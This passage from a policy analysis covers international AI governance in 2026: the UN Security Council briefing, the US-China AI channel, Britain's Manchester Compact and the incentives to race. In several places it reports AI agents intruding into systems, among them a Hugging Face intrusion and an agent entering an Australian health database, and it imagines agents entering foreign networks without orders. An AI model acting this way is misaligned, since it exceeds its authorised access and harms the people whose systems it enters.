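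The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and warned countries against forming cliques that force others to take sides, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He said every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and he promoted open-source models, which China favours. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, which is a much weaker position than agreeing to let foreigners inspect Chinese laboratories.

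Other members wanted more. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, called for a single set of global standards, and his French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the world must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned that "today's hesitation" could become "tomorrow's catastrophe", so the worry extends beyond rich countries.

The heads of American AI companies also asked for more international control than their own government would accept. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for assessing what the most advanced models can do, Xinhua reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI said competing countries had come together over powerful technologies before, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more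 powerful* (2026). Both companies have a commercial reason to prefer international rules, since holding back alone would put them at a greater disadvantage than a rule that also binds their competitors.

Bengio went furthest, asking countries to agree that nobody should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. He said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. The training requirement would cover unreleased models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. He also called for frontier AI licences and compulsory liability insurance. He was speaking for himself and did not mention the panel or its brief in his speech.

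The meeting was a briefing, so members gave speeches and did not negotiate a text. The United States or China could veto a binding resolution, as could Britain, France or Russia.

On the same day, the Australian prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics. That incident is better evidence that AI failures cross borders than the Hugging Face intrusion, which mainly involved two American companies. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that session's General Debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. In his account for the Center on International Cooperation, Joris de Mooij counts the panel's brief as part of the background to the Council meeting, but he does not suggest that it changed any government's mind.

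### The United States and China

The day before the Council met, Donald Trump said in a speech that the United States would reject efforts to control AI. Three days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced an agreement with China on AI.

The United States and China each published their own text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Under each, the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meeting next in November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions the UN panel.

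The U.S. and Chinese accounts even used different terms for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

The bigger gap is in the channel's purpose. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had talked about a possible "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. The published passages include a promise of a channel but no duty to notify anyone.

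Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. That history suggests the channel lacks an agreed list of events that each government must report to the other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree on such a list until 1971. It included any unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. A list for AI might begin with an agent that gets into the other country's power grid or military networks without orders from any government.

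Trump and Xi met again in November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump said there that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

After the talks, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

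At the forum, Xi called for human control of AI. Bessent's account is compatible with that but more specific. The commitment it describes would be easy to keep without changing much, because even an officer who approves a hundred targets in an hour is involved in the decision. According to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The UN panel could not assess it in any case, because its mandate excludes military AI.

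The United States opposes global governance of AI, but not all coordination. At a June summit in Washington for the US-led Pax Silica partnership, State Department official Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and urged free-market economies to work together, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Washington seems willing to coordinate when it chooses the partners and subjects. So far it has been most specific about safety in its dealings with China, its main rival, because an AI incident between the two could be mistaken for an attack.

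### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an "honest broker", as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September. On 30 November he gave the plan more detail and a name, the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

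1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

A government could endorse these aims without doing anything new. A deadline for reports and a right of access to unreleased models would make the second and third much more demanding. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, and those details will show how demanding Britain intends the compact to be.

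The announcement does not mention the UN panel, although its second guardrail resembles the incident reporting the panel discusses in its brief. The compact is so far only a British proposal, and no other government has signed it. The G20 works by consensus, so the objections Kratsios raised in New York could block the compact or reduce it to general principles.

Britain is also asking others to accept obligations it has not yet put into its own law. It will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is defensible because most of the developers Britain worries about are abroad. But if the talks fail, Britain will have gone a year or more without an agreement or a law. It can offer expertise straight away, and Burnham has said he will open the institute's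 work to other countries.

### The European Union and developing countries

The European Union already has a binding AI law, so it has less to lose from international rules than countries without one. Its companies would gain if foreign competitors had to meet similar requirements. When the Assembly appointed the panel, the EU also spoke for Australia, Canada, South Korea and a dozen others in a statement that stressed the panel members' scientific independence. Some EU governments had raised AI at the Security Council before the September meeting. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international peace on 31 December 2025 that recognised both AI's potential and the risks of using it irresponsibly.

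The Group of 77's main concern is access to AI. Speaking for the group in February, Uruguay focused on public services, education and health. Governments with few AI experts and little computing power have good reason to fear being left out, and some safety rules could limit their access further. A ban on releasing the weights of powerful models, for example, would stop people from removing the models' safeguards, but it would also take away models that a university in a poor country can run for free. China's support for open-source models therefore appeals to many of these governments for reasons that have little to do with safety. An agreement that offered training and computing power along with safety rules would probably attract more of them.

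Since the brief came out, the clearest call to use the panel's work has come from UN Secretary-General Guterres rather than a government. At a Security Council debate on 24 November, he said the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, and that they must use it and the Global Dialogue to build cooperation. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common ways to verify risks, and eventually a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He cited the panel as an institution, and the news report does not connect his proposals to the brief.

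| Initiative | What exists in writing | What someone only said | Reference to the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement, September | Matching announcements of a dialogue and an incident channel | Bessent spoke of notifying each other about incidents | None in the AI passages |
| Security Council meeting, 23 September | No negotiated text | Calls for standards, licensing and a ban on AI-made biological weapons | None in Bengio's speech |
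| US–China talks, November | None reported on military AI | Bessent: humans always involved in military decisions | None reported |
| Manchester Compact | A British proposal with four guardrails | Burnham hopes for agreement during Britain's presidency | None |
| Guterres's framework | No agreement | A call for common baselines and independent oversight | Names the panel, but not the brief |

### Why governments hold back

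The closest American officials come to giving a reason for not coordinating is fear of falling behind. Whether that fear should stop two rivals from agreeing depends on how much each values winning. Suppose a country scores an outcome at 4 if both sides slow down, 3 if it races ahead while the other slows down, 2 if neither slows down, and 0 if it slows down alone. Racing ahead alone scores less than slowing down together because the winner gets a lead but still faces the dangers of unsafe AI. If the rival will keep the agreement with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better when *p* is greater than two-thirds.

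A country with these preferences wants an agreement and only needs to trust its rival enough. But if a lead is worth 5 instead of 3, the country does better by racing, however much it trusts its rival. Bengio told the Council that this is "a race where everyone loses", which fits the first case. Trump talks about AI as a race the United States must win, which fits the second. The disagreement is partly about facts, because a government that came to think loss of control more likely would value a lead less. This is one way the panel's evidence could matter to a government that voted against the panel.

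Checking compliance can raise *p*. It can also help in the second case, if inspectors would catch a cheat before it gained much of a lead. Satellites can find a large data centre, and its electricity use gives some idea of its size. Neither can show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a model that breaks the agreement. To find that out, inspectors would need access to the developer's records, and the same access would be useful to a spy.

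This is a problem even for narrow bans like the one Amodei suggested. More than 180 countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union was one of the first members and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards. Governments could sign a ban on using AI to make such weapons without admitting inspectors, which would make the ban popular but might also make it weak. Amodei's second proposal, for evaluation and verification, is harder to agree on but more useful.

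Secrecy discourages governments from reporting incidents. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network through an unknown software flaw, a full report would reveal the flaw and the agent's capabilities to Beijing. Washington might prefer to say nothing. The incidents that most need reporting through the US–China channel are thus also the ones most valuable to a security service. In a first message, Washington could leave out most of the sensitive details and say only that nobody ordered the intrusion and which connections to block. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it. Each government might find that decision easier if the other had already used the channel to report smaller incidents.

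The countries that host the leading developers would bear most of the losses from strict rules, in revenue and perhaps in military advantage. Most other countries have no leading laboratories to regulate, so they would lose very little, but they are exposed to some of the danger. This helps explain why 117 countries could vote for the panel so easily, and why a large majority at the UN is little evidence that strict rules would work.

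### Would a small group achieve more than the UN?

Moisés Naím argued in *Minilateralism* (2009) that governments should bring together the smallest number of countries that can make the largest difference to a problem, rather than seek agreement among nearly 200. AI seems well suited to this approach because two countries host almost all the leading developers. Those two can also discuss secrets with each other that neither would share with the whole General Assembly.

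The history of nuclear testing gives this argument some support. In July 1963, after years of slow talks in larger groups, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 other countries later joined. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had harmed people far beyond the three countries. But France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere, and the original three kept testing underground. Each side could also detect the banned explosions from abroad, which is not true of training an AI model.

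A small group works only if it includes the right countries and they agree. Like-minded democracies could more easily write strict rules, but without China, and perhaps without the United States, those rules would miss many of the models that matter. The United States and China alone would cover most of those models, and they have so far agreed in writing on a dialogue and a channel. Moving the talks from the UN to a smaller group would not change what either country is willing to accept, so the UN's slowness is not the main obstacle.

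The case for a universal forum starts with the idea that everyone AI could harm should have a say in its rules. Bengio told the Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". In the Australian incident, an American company's agent got into a government database, but Australia has no place in the channel between Washington and Beijing. Two powers could also agree, in the name of safety, on rules that favor their own companies, for example by making advanced models hard for anyone else to build.

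Legitimacy can also affect whether rules work. Developers in other countries can build on open models, so an agreement between two governments would eventually need many more governments to enforce it. Those governments will be less willing to enforce rules they had no part in writing. Universal forums let every government take part, but they often produce vague texts, as the Geneva summary showed.

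Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN is "not in the driver's seat" on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". De Mooij similarly thinks the UN's universal processes might eventually bring the coalitions and the US–China deal together. The 1963 treaty developed in roughly this way, with three governments writing it and then opening it to all countries.

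The United States and China could protect other countries without waiting for that to happen. Each could promise to warn any country, not only the other, when an AI agent from one of its companies has entered that country's systems. They would give up very little, and neither would have to accept the global governance that Washington rejects.
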